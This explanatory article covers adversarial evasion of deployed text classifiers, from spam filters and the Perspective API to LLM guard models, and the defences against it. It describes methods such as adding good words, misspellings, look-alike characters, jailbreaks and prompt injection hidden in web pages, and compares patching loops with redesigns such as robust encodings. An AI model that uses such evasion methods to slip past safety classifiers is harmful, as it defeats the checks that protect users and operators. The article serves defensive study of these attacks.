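# Attack surface reduction for deployed text classifiers: finding and closing adversarial vulnerabilities after release

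## How a deployed text classifier can be fooled

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to a category, such as spam or not spam. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, publishers to find abusive comments, and AI companies to decide which requests a language model may answer. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*.

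Spammers, harassers and people who want forbidden help from an AI model all have reason to look for exploits, which are repeatable ways of writing inputs that the classifier misjudges. Getting a harmful text classified as harmless is called evasion. Operators respond with patches, changes made after release to close a known exploit. People disagree about how far patching can go. Some expect to find and fix every exploit. Others would rather redesign the system to remove whole classes of exploit, and still others accept that some exploits will always succeed and try to make them require more effort.

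### From text to score to decision

In most text classifiers, a model gives the text a numerical score, and the system blocks or flags the text if that score is above a threshold.

Classic spam filters compute the score by adding up weights, one for each word. In a naive Bayes filter the score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

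The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term compares how often a word appears in spam with how often it appears in legitimate mail, so a typical spam word gets a positive weight and a typical office word a negative one. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each category, words occur independently of one another.

A guard model is a text classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model, and it is often a language model itself. Meta's Llama Guard begins its output with the word "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) describes how to turn this into a score. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word it output, the score is *p* for "unsafe" and 1 − *p* for "safe". *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a plain gate, which blocks every request scoring 0.50 or more, with a tiered gate, which blocks at 0.90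 and lets everything under 0.30 through. For requests in between, the language model writes an answer and the guard model scores that instead. Anthropic applies such classifiers to every user request to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models.

A classifier can miss harmful texts or wrongly flag harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive, 200 of them harmful, and a filter catches 190 of the 200 but also flags 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful texts that it catches, is 95%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, is 1%. About a third of the flagged emails (98 of 288) are still harmless, because harmless mail is much more common. The F1 score combines missed texts and false alarms into a single figure from 0 to 100, and here it is about 78.

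Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Operators usually choose it using labelled test examples, but Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, point out that this doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate in actual use. Fine adjustment may also be impossible, since the language models they asked for scores returned only 10 or 11 different values. An operator who worries more about misses than false alarms can also deliberately block a band of requests that are very probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this band a safety margin.

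### The attack surface

The term "attack surface" comes from software security. Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 features of Windows that were likely to give an attacker a way in, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing extended the list to 20 and turned it into a general way to compare two versions of a system. They argued that counting known bugs misses undiscovered ones and treats trivial and serious bugs alike. They proposed counting opportunities for attack instead, along three dimensions: the things an attacker could take over or use, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights that protect them. By this count, a default installation of Windows Server 2003 had a much smaller attack surface than earlier versions.

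For a deployed text classifier, the attack surface is everything about it that an attacker can reach and use. It has four parts.

An attacker can exploit the way text is encoded. Software splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model scores it, and two spellings that look the same to a human reader can produce quite different tokens. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, sort the known manipulations by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. The text being classified can also hijack classifiers built on language models. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) finds that checking the model's confidence does not reliably stop this.

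The decision boundary, which separates texts that score above the threshold from those that score below it, is another part of the attack surface. Training examples constrain the boundary where ordinary texts are plentiful. Elsewhere its position is an accident of training, and an attacker can write texts that fall in those regions.

Services also differ in how much they reveal to users about the classifier's output. Some return the exact score. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier on a recent Claude model declines a request, the reply contains a refusal and usually the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", but no score.

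The last point of attack is the data the operator uses to retrain the classifier. Much of it comes from users, and any attackers among them can plant examples in it, which is known as poisoning. User reports can be numerous. In 2024, one of Gmail's language models was reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam a day than before, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024).

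The comparison with Windows is limited in two ways. An administrator can close a socket that nobody needs, but a spam filter has to accept mail from strangers. The two systems also differ in what counts as a flaw. Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as a gap between what a system was meant to do and what it does. Their example is a program that should reject any input longer than 512 characters but fails to check the length. A programmer can write down that rule, but nobody can write down the rule for spam, so developers have to use a few hundred thousand labelled emails in its place.

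### A toy filter, a patch and the next exploit

A spammer can exploit a simple spam filter that adds up word weights, ignores words it has no weight for, and blocks any message that scores above 3. If "free" has a weight of +2.0 and "winner" +2.5, a message with both words scores 4.5 and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" (−1.0) and "invoice" (−0.8) lowers the score to 2.7, so the message passes with its sales pitch intact.

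The operator notices and patches the filter by setting the weights of "meeting" and "invoice" to zero, so the old trick fails. But other words still have negative weights, including "agenda" (−0.9) and "colleague" (−0.8), and the spammer switches to those. Meanwhile, an office worker writes, "Are you free for a meeting about the offer and the invoice?" The word "offer" has a weight of +1.5, and the message scored 1.7 before the patch.

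| Words that carry weight | Score before the patch | Score after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| free, winner (spam) | 4.5, blocked | 4.5, blocked |
| free, winner, meeting, invoice (spam) | 2.7, passes | 4.5, blocked |
| free, winner, agenda, colleague (spam) | 2.8, passes | 2.8, passes |
| free, offer, meeting, invoice (legitimate) | 1.7, passes | 3.5, blocked |

The patch closed one exploit, left a similar one open and created a false positive. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 instead would have stopped both spam variants in the table, but only until the spammer added a third office word. It would also have blocked every legitimate message scoring between 2.5 and 3.

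### What the attacker can see

The attacker's access determines how hard it is to find "meeting" and "invoice". Someone who has a copy of the toy filter can read the weights directly, without sending any trial messages. Someone who sees only scores can send "free winner", which scores 4.5, then "free winner meeting", which scores 3.5, and infer that "meeting" has a weight of −1.0. Testing each further word takes one more query.

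An attacker who sees only decisions has a harder time, because both of those messages come back blocked and the difference between their scores stays hidden. This attacker needs a message that scores barely above 3, where a single office word can change the decision. Each query then shows whether a particular word does so. Hiding the scores therefore slows the search but doesn't stop it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker can send queries but has little or no knowledge of the system, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. It counts both score-based and decision-based attacks as black-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) instead classifies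 score-based attacks as gray-box.

A neural network has no list of word weights to read, but an attacker who holds the model can compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the input would move the score most. This works best on images, where a pixel can be made very slightly darker. A word can only be replaced by another word or spelling, so attacks on text involve more searching. Real attackers may use simpler methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had manipulated with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

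### Good words against real spam filters

The toy filter is a simplified version of those in a real experiment. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights, but whose weights are set in training to separate the two categories as well as possible. Both had just under 290,000 features, mostly words. Lowd and Meek fixed the false-positive rate at 10% (high, partly because users mislabel mail) and asked how many "good words", words typical of legitimate email, a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

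| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Querying, taking the first good words found | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Querying, keeping only the best words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

The spammer in the two lower rows saw only the filter's decisions. A spammer who guessed had to add words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with them. The figures for guessing are best cases. The newswire vocabulary that got spam past naive Bayes with 112 words needed 735 against the other filter, and a spammer without feedback would not have known which vocabulary to use. The bottom row shows tens of thousands of queries. Lowd and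 Meek thought 100,000 was reasonable for someone who wants to get 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat with queries. It missed 31% less spam at the same false-positive rate, yet nine well-chosen words were enough to get a typical blocked spam past it. Some of its accuracy came from a few very informative words with large weights. One of these alone supplied 63% of what a typical blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

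This is why average accuracy is a poor measure of security. In the earlier example with 200 harmful emails in 10,000, a filter that blocked nothing would be 98% accurate. A high true-positive rate is more informative, but it describes only the harmful texts that people happened to collect, and an attacker does not draw from that collection at random. Any harmful text can be rewritten in a great many ways that serve the same purpose, and the attacker needs only one of them to score below the threshold. If a classifier caught 99% of the rewritings and attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and about 95% in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each answer can do better than one who guesses blindly. The attacker can then use a successful rewriting in a million messages. Even a small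 change can be enough. In a 2023 thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, Xu changed classifiers' decisions by replacing a single word about as often as earlier methods did by replacing several.

Lowd and Meek found one effective defence, frequent retraining. Before retraining, adding up to 100 good words to spam cut the amount blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After they added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, with good words inserted into the spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and often slightly more. The result is encouraging, but they did not test what happens when the spammer searches again for words that fool the retrained filter. The defence depends on operators retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

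### Misspellings and the Perspective API

Abuse detectors had similar trouble. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how toxic a comment is. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it launched in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

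In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and misspelled the offensive words or broke them up with dots or spaces. They had no access to the model beyond its toxicity scores. Their changes lowered the scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Writing "idiiot" for "idiot" lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%. It was just as easy to produce the opposite error. When the researchers added "not" so that the phrases no longer insulted anyone, the phrases still scored 65% or more. The test used only nine hand-picked phrases, so it cannot establish how often such changes worked in general, but the researchers did see that a misspelling that lowered one phrase's score was likely to do the same in another.

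Jigsaw retrained the model several times in the following years. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested an updated version on a new benchmark and still found serious failures in several categories of toxic language. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published no version numbers or change logs, so outsiders can't easily tell which update, if any, closed the 2017 exploit.

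Hosseini and colleagues suggested three remedies. Jigsaw could train the model on misspelled insults, though they doubted it was practical to cover every variant of every word. It could run a spell checker before the classifier, a simple form of input normalisation, but this could cause more false alarms. Or it could temporarily suspend users after repeated failed attempts, since an attacker has to try many misspellings before one gets through.

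## The view that every exploit can be found and fixed

When someone reports a security flaw to a software company, an engineer reproduces it and writes a patch, and the company tests and releases the patched version. The company repeats this routine for each new report. People who expect to find and fix every exploit regard a trick that fools a text classifier as one more bug that the same routine can fix.

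### Exploits as software bugs

Spring and Bawa, officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argue in *AI Red Teaming* that AI systems are a type of software and that ordinary software testing should cover them. People often object that AI is too unpredictable for this, since a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software has always had this problem. In 2021, changing one or a few bytes in the data sent to the web server NGINX could give an attacker total control of the machine. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy device called the Therac-25 killed several patients because its software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order, a kind of error that is hard to reproduce or trace to particular lines of code. Testers have worked on such problems for over four decades. Spring and Bawa think AI requires some adaptation of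 their methods, but "none so large as to warrant a drastically different approach".

Lai and Spring concede a little more in another CISA article, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They want AI developers to adopt the standard practices, including public identification numbers for flaws (CVE IDs), but accept that inputs designed to force a misclassification are "practically different" from ordinary failures to check input. A programmer can fix a missing length check permanently, whereas the patch to the toy spam filter dealt with only two words. To fix a neural network, the operator usually has to change the training data and retrain, which can alter the classifier's decisions on unrelated texts.

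Software engineers catch side effects by keeping every old test and rerunning them all after each change. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) applies this practice to text classifiers. In its tool, a language model proposes test sentences likely to fool the classifier, and a person keeps the valid ones. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with it as with an earlier tool. Among 24 people without technical training, who were looking for harmless political statements that Perspective scored as toxic, the gain was about tenfold.

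Retesting matters because a fix can introduce new errors. One sentiment classifier rated neutral statements about immigration as negative. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained it on the failed tests, it often overcorrected and labeled even "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. They found the new error by retesting and corrected it with another round of training. These were ordinary mistakes, though, and nobody was trying to get around the repaired model.

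### Build, Attack, Defend

Kalin, Noever and Dozier (2020), in *Systematic Attack Surface Reduction for Deployed Sentiment Analysis Models*, applied the routine to exploits. In their Build, Attack and Defend cycle, a team first records how the classifier performs on normal and unusual text, then measures how each known attack changes that performance, and finally adds a defence and stores the attacks it detects for later review. Security teams usually have a "red team" attack and a "blue team" defend, but Kalin and colleagues give both jobs to one "green team".

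They tried the cycle on Sentiment140 and Perspective, two public services whose models they could not inspect. Sentiment140, built by a Stanford team, labels a text positive, neutral or negative. The test texts came from the Jigsaw toxicity data, a public collection of comments labelled by people. They used 100 examples for each category, such as threats and insults. The attacks doubled vowels or replaced them with similar-looking characters.

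The attack backfired on Sentiment140, which rated only 31% of the threats as negative with their original spellings but 69% with the altered ones. Kalin and colleagues point out that Sentiment140 wasn't designed for toxic comments. The 31% baseline is probably the more useful finding here.

Perspective did better against single-vowel changes, which moved its scores by less than 5% in the main experiment, although in the paper's introductory example, changing one letter of "I hate people" lowered the score from 82% to 30%. Changing vowels throughout a comment was more effective. In every category, at least one comment in a hundred had its toxicity score fall by 70%, enough to pass as harmless, but this result does not show how often the attack succeeded.

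The defence is a version of the spell checker that Hosseini and colleagues had suggested three years earlier. It finds every word that isn't English, looks up the nearest real words, writes a version of the comment with each candidate, and scores every version. The operator uses the highest toxicity score. For the lookup, Kalin and colleagues suggest Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers. But they also note that it doesn't inherently handle words missing from its training data, and many disguised words will be missing. Their other suggestion, a list of common character substitutions, seems more practical.

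Kalin and colleagues call each attack surface they demonstrate "detectable and preventable". Their attacks replace or double vowels in English comments. They write that filtering can restore the original accuracy, but they give no scores for the defended services and no false-positive rate. False positives matter because a harmless comment containing a surname or a slang word would also get the score of its most toxic reading. They say their method relies on known attacks and does not search for new ones, which they compare to "zero-days", software flaws that attackers exploit before any protection exists.

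### Sangfor's retraining loop

The fullest version of this approach in production comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a guard model to businesses such as banks. Sangfor uses defensive retraining, which means adding examples of exploits to the classifier's training data and training it again. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company automated most of this work. Before that, its blue team found an exploit, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled new examples and engineers retrained the model. Each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle three or four a month.

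A round starts when the guard model has let something harmful through. Sometimes the cause is a new jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, such as rewriting a harmful request in classical Chinese. At other times the wording is ordinary but the type of harm is new to the model, such as confident but dangerous advice to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak. Reports come from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums, and a novelty score helps pick out unfamiliar traffic. The blue team confirms the failure, collects at least 30 examples and writes down what separates harmful text from harmless text. For gambling, the test is whether a text helps or encourages someone to gamble, so a question about how banks can detect illegal money flows is harmless.

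Language models then turn the examples into about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless, normally split equally between Chinese and English. For a new jailbreak style, the models identify its features and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000, half of them harmful. They restyle harmless requests too, so that the guard model does not learn to block everything in classical Chinese. For a new type of harm, they write variations on the 30 examples, along with harmless texts on the same subject.

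The system then automatically checks that each sample has the right format and label, using instructions derived from the blue team's boundary. It also checks coverage. A batch for a jailbreak must include all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, and 20% to 30% of its harmless samples must be near misses, which closely resemble harmful ones. In a batch for a new type of harm, all the harmless samples must be near misses. Anything that fails goes back for correction.

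Next, the system selects the samples most useful for training the deployed model. It runs the model on each sample eight times and counts the sample as hard if the model is ever wrong or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. It keeps all the hard samples and adds one easy sample for every two hard ones on the label the model handles better, and one for every four on the other label. In the gambling round, 2,080 of the 4,000 samples were hard. The published totals imply that about 1,520 of these were harmful and 560 harmless, so the system added roughly 380 easy harmful samples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a training set of 2,740.

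The system then trains a new guard model on the samples kept from every round so far, starting each time from the same small base model (Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters). Because training restarts from the base model, a failed round doesn't affect the next version. Keeping the old samples is meant to prevent regressions, where the new version misjudges inputs that the old one judged correctly.

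What happens to the new model depends on its F1 scores on test examples of the new threat and of all earlier ones.

| Test result | Action |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new training data |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Repair |

A model that scored 97 on the new threat but lost 6 points on an old one would therefore go to repair. Repair is further training by reinforcement learning that penalises missed threats more than false alarms and gives most weight to samples the model still gets wrong. The repaired model has to pass the same test. If a second attempt at the threat also fails, people take over.

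The rule compares each version only with the one before, so the score for an earlier threat could fall four points in every round without stopping a release. This hasn't happened so far. The score for classical Chinese was 96.65 when Sangfor first dealt with it and 96.24 five rounds later.

### What the loop achieved

From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system closed 14 of them. Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six, three of which are shown below as F1 scores. Bold type marks the version trained to deal with each threat.

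| Version | Classical Chinese | False territorial claims | Help with gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.68 | 21.56 | 52.42 |
| 1 | **96.65** | 24.62 | 58.05 |
| 2 | 96.11 | **98.98** | 55.46 |
| 3 | 95.56 | 98.85 | 59.97 |
| 4 | 95.23 | 99.36 | **98.61** |
| 5 | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.03 |
| 6 | 96.24 | 99.12 | 98.20 |

The score for each threat jumped in the round devoted to it and stayed high afterwards, and scores on six general safety benchmarks held roughly steady. But a patch for one threat did little for the others. The gambling score stayed between 55 and 60 through three updates and rose only when Sangfor trained on gambling.

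A round takes about 16 hours: two for people to confirm the failure and prepare the examples, five to generate samples, three to check and select them, and six to train on eight high-end graphics processors. Repair, which two of the six rounds needed, adds about eight hours. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

Ming and colleagues also trained on different parts of the same batch to test whether the choice of samples matters. The results for gambling were as follows.

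| Samples used | Number | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Hard ones, more easy ones on the weaker label | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| Hard ones, more easy ones on the stronger label (Sangfor's choice) | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

Training only on the model's mistakes was clearly worse. The model had been letting gambling content through, so most of its mistakes were on harmful texts, and training on them made it block too much. The selection method was only slightly better than training on all 4,000 samples. It caught seven more of the 357 harmful test texts and wrongly flagged two fewer of the 399 harmless ones. In the role-play round the two methods did almost equally well, so the main benefit of selection is shorter training time.

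The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate Sangfor's samples are weak in such languages, so the samples were poor, and the blue team took over after two failed attempts. An attacker could exploit this, because any kind of text the generating models write badly will also be hard for the loop to patch. The loop also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not yet cover attacks spread over a longer conversation.

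The authors have an interest in the product, since two of them work at Sangfor and the first author did the research as an intern there. They chose which six threats to report in detail and drew the main test sets from Sangfor's own traffic. One of these sets, on dangerous safety advice, has only 128 harmful and 56 harmless texts. However, they have released the test sets, and they also tried the final version on three jailbreak methods reproduced from other researchers' work, with F1 scores of 94, 97 and 92. Those three sets contain no harmless texts, so false alarms cannot lower the scores, which mean that the model missed about 11%, 6% and 14% of the attacks. This is a large improvement on version 0, which missed between 30% and 44%.

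### Evidence from outside Sangfor

Academic researchers have found similar benefits from regular retraining. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, focusing on universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful tasks. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the share missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. The detector labelled the new data itself, which worked as well as using the correct labels.

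This is good evidence that exploits in circulation can change slowly enough for a classifier to keep up. It is weaker evidence of how a classifier would fare against a determined opponent, because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. They also expect self-labelling to fail against an entirely new kind of jailbreak. Most of the jailbreaks came from a simulation, which used votes on a sharing website to estimate what people were using each day.

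Large AI companies also use the routine. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two cases. In the first, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for the user, and combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The second case involved classifiers and took longer. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of the classifiers, after which the institute tested again.

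By the end, the safeguard was harder to beat, but not every exploit had been fixed. The institute could still find universal jailbreaks, though it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off bans for the test, but an ordinary user who set off that many flags would probably have been banned.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI finds and fixes vulnerabilities in Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent. The attacks hide instructions in pages or emails that the agent reads. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find such attacks, and it uses the successful ones to retrain the agent and improve other safeguards. The agent is not a classifier, but the cycle of attack and repair is the same. OpenAI expects this cycle to reduce the risk substantially, but considers prompt injection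 "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### What would have to be true

The view is right only if operators find exploits before those exploits do much harm. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are counted from when the blue team starts confirming a failure, and the exploit may have been working for some time by then. Each of the six rounds reported in detail followed a threat that the deployed model had let through on customer traffic. Such a delay is tolerable for spam, where most of the damage comes from volume, but much less so if a single answer could help someone make a weapon.

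Patches must also carry over to exploits that nobody has reported yet. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, show how much depends on this. They argue that developers who patch errors as they appear tacitly assume that the errors are finite in number and will all eventually turn up. Suppose that this is true, that there are *M* errors, that each round reveals one of them at random (possibly one already fixed), and that an attempted fix works with probability *p*. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is

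$$\frac{M}{p}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1M\right)$$

Finding and fixing 1,000 errors takes about 7,500 rounds if every fix works, and the last error alone takes 1,000 rounds on average to appear. If the errors fall into 50 groups of 20 and one fix can close a whole group, about 450 rounds are enough, even if only half the fixes work.

Sangfor's loop is closer to the second case, since it trains on about 30 examples to counter a whole technique or type of harm. That makes the view more plausible than it would be if each patch stopped only one prompt. However, Chang and colleagues had in mind errors such as those of self-driving cars, which occur without anyone searching for the system's weak points. Attackers look for whatever still works and share it. A rare exploit may therefore become common soon after someone discovers it, which increases the harm but also makes the exploit easier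 for the operator to notice.

Finally, patching must not require too much computing or human effort, or block too many harmless texts. The computing will probably stay manageable. Sangfor started with about 200,000 training records and adds 2,000 to 2,800 for each threat, so at seven threats a month its training set would take about a year to double. Human effort is also modest, at about two hours a threat, provided that few threats need the blue team to take over. It is harder to tell how many harmless texts would be blocked by mistake. Chang and colleagues note that frequent retraining creates more opportunities for regressions, and Sangfor's deployment rule sets no limit on false alarms in everyday traffic. Ming and colleagues give false-positive rates for test sets on gambling and role-play, but not for the ordinary requests that make up most of what customers send.

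## The view that whole classes of exploit should be removed by design

Sangfor's guard model stayed poor at recognising gambling through three updates that dealt with other threats. People who favour redesign think an operator should expect this from patching. An attacker can produce new variants of a text faster than anyone can collect them, so it makes more sense to find and remove something that many exploits have in common. Web programmers did this when attackers kept typing database commands into online forms. They stopped listing dangerous inputs and had the database treat everything from a form as plain data.

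In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) counted 431,842,320 variants of "the movie was miserable" that an attacker can write with at most one small typo inside each word. Adding four randomly misspelled copies of each training text raised the share of texts that the classifier still judged correctly under attack only from 6.6% to 12.2%.

Researchers developed most of the alternatives between 2019 and 2023, for classifiers much smaller than today's guard models.

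### Cleaning the text first

Computers store each character as a number from a standard called Unicode, which had 143,859 characters in 2021. Many different sequences of numbers produce text that looks the same on screen. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a", some characters are invisible, and others reverse the order of the text or delete the character before them.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) made up to five such changes to toxic comments and reduced an IBM toxicity classifier's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters were the only kind that had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokenizer discards them. If so, IBM had blocked that whole class of exploits without collecting examples of them.

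An operator can do the same deliberately by normalising the input. Software deletes the invisible characters, carries out any deletion or reordering commands, and replaces each look-alike with its ordinary counterpart. Look-alikes are the hardest to handle because someone has to draw up a table of replacements for all of Unicode. Normalisation can also damage legitimate text, such as Persian, which uses an invisible character inside many ordinary words.

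Boucher and colleagues also tested a more general remedy, which turns the text into an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the classifier receives roughly what a person would see. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike characters. It also lowered translation quality on ordinary sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR software sometimes misread them. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) later bypassed this defence in *When Vision Fails*, cutting the accuracy of an OCR-protected toxicity classifier from 87.6% to 31.8%, although one more input filter blocks their attack.

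*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models now recognise many look-alike characters and substitute the correct ones, but still miss some.

Simple rules can also undo cruder disguises. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) describes a clean-up step for a classifier that finds Facebook posts begging for likes and comments. One of its rules removes characters inserted between the letters of a word, similar to the dots that Hosseini and colleagues used against Perspective.

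### Correcting or absorbing misspellings

Misspellings made of ordinary letters need a different treatment. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) used a word recogniser, a neural network that guesses the intended words, to correct text before it reached a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT. Changing a single well-chosen character lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser raised it to 75%.

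They were surprised to find that a recogniser that made fewer mistakes did not always give better protection. Protection also depended on how many different outputs the recogniser produced for variants of the same text, because each output gives the attacker another chance to find one that the classifier misjudges. When Jones and colleagues let the attacker put a typo in every word, a classifier with this kind of recogniser averaged only 35.3% accuracy across six tasks.

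Google's RETVec instead changes how the classifier represents words (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It has no fixed vocabulary, so it can represent any misspelling. It writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, takes up to 16 characters per word, and passes the resulting 384 digits to a small neural network, which turns them into 256 numbers that represent the word. Google trained the network on words from 157 languages, with up to a quarter of the characters in a word altered, to give a word and its misspellings similar representations. In the paper's tests, classifiers using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than others when a fifth of the words contained typos.

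Google (2023) reported that switching Gmail's spam filter to RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false-positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the filter's use of Google's specialised processors by 83%. This is the best evidence that redesign can work in a large deployed system, because moving the threshold could not have reduced both misses and false alarms. But Google didn't publish the underlying rates or separate the benefit of resisting disguised words from that of a generally better model. RETVec also doesn't guarantee that a misspelling will leave the decision unchanged. It gives a misspelled word a representation close to that of the original, and an attacker can still look for cases where the small difference changes the decision.

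In 2025, Meta made a more limited change in Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that detects jailbreaks and attempts to hijack a language model. It adjusted how the classifier splits text into tokens so that extra spaces and broken-up words would disrupt it less. This does not affect jailbreaks written in normally spaced, correctly spelled words.

### Giving every variant the same code

Jones and colleagues wanted the small differences to disappear entirely. Their robust encodings replace each word with a code before the classifier sees it, and a word shares its code with its misspellings. Let α be the function that turns a text into codes and *g* the classifier that reads them, so that the whole system is *f*(*x*) = *g*(α(*x*)). The proof that an attacker cannot change the decision takes two lines:

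$$\alpha(x')=\alpha(x)\quad\text{for every allowed variant }x'\text{ of }x,$$

$$\text{so}\quad f(x')=g(\alpha(x'))=g(\alpha(x))=f(x).$$

Suppose the toy spam filter assigns code 17 to "free" and to the misspellings "fere" and "frree". The filter weights each word using only its code, so all three get the same weight, +2.0. The proof works for any classifier, however complicated, because it doesn't depend on what *g* does with the codes.

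Giving a word and its typos the same code causes problems when a typo is itself another word. Deleting a letter turns "free" into "fee", so "fee" also needs code 17, and every bank email about fees then counts as containing a spam word. Two words can also share a misspelling. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so a full guarantee requires them to share a code. These links form chains, which put "at" and "about" in the same group even though they share no misspelling.

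Jones and colleagues therefore also built a version that keeps common words apart, even though some texts then have variants with different codes. For those texts, the system runs the classifier on every code sequence an attacker could produce and checks whether the answer is always the same. This is usually quick. In a set of short film reviews, 66% of the texts had only one possible sequence, though in another of the six tasks the figure was 25%.

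The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks, which include judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. All four systems use BERT.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

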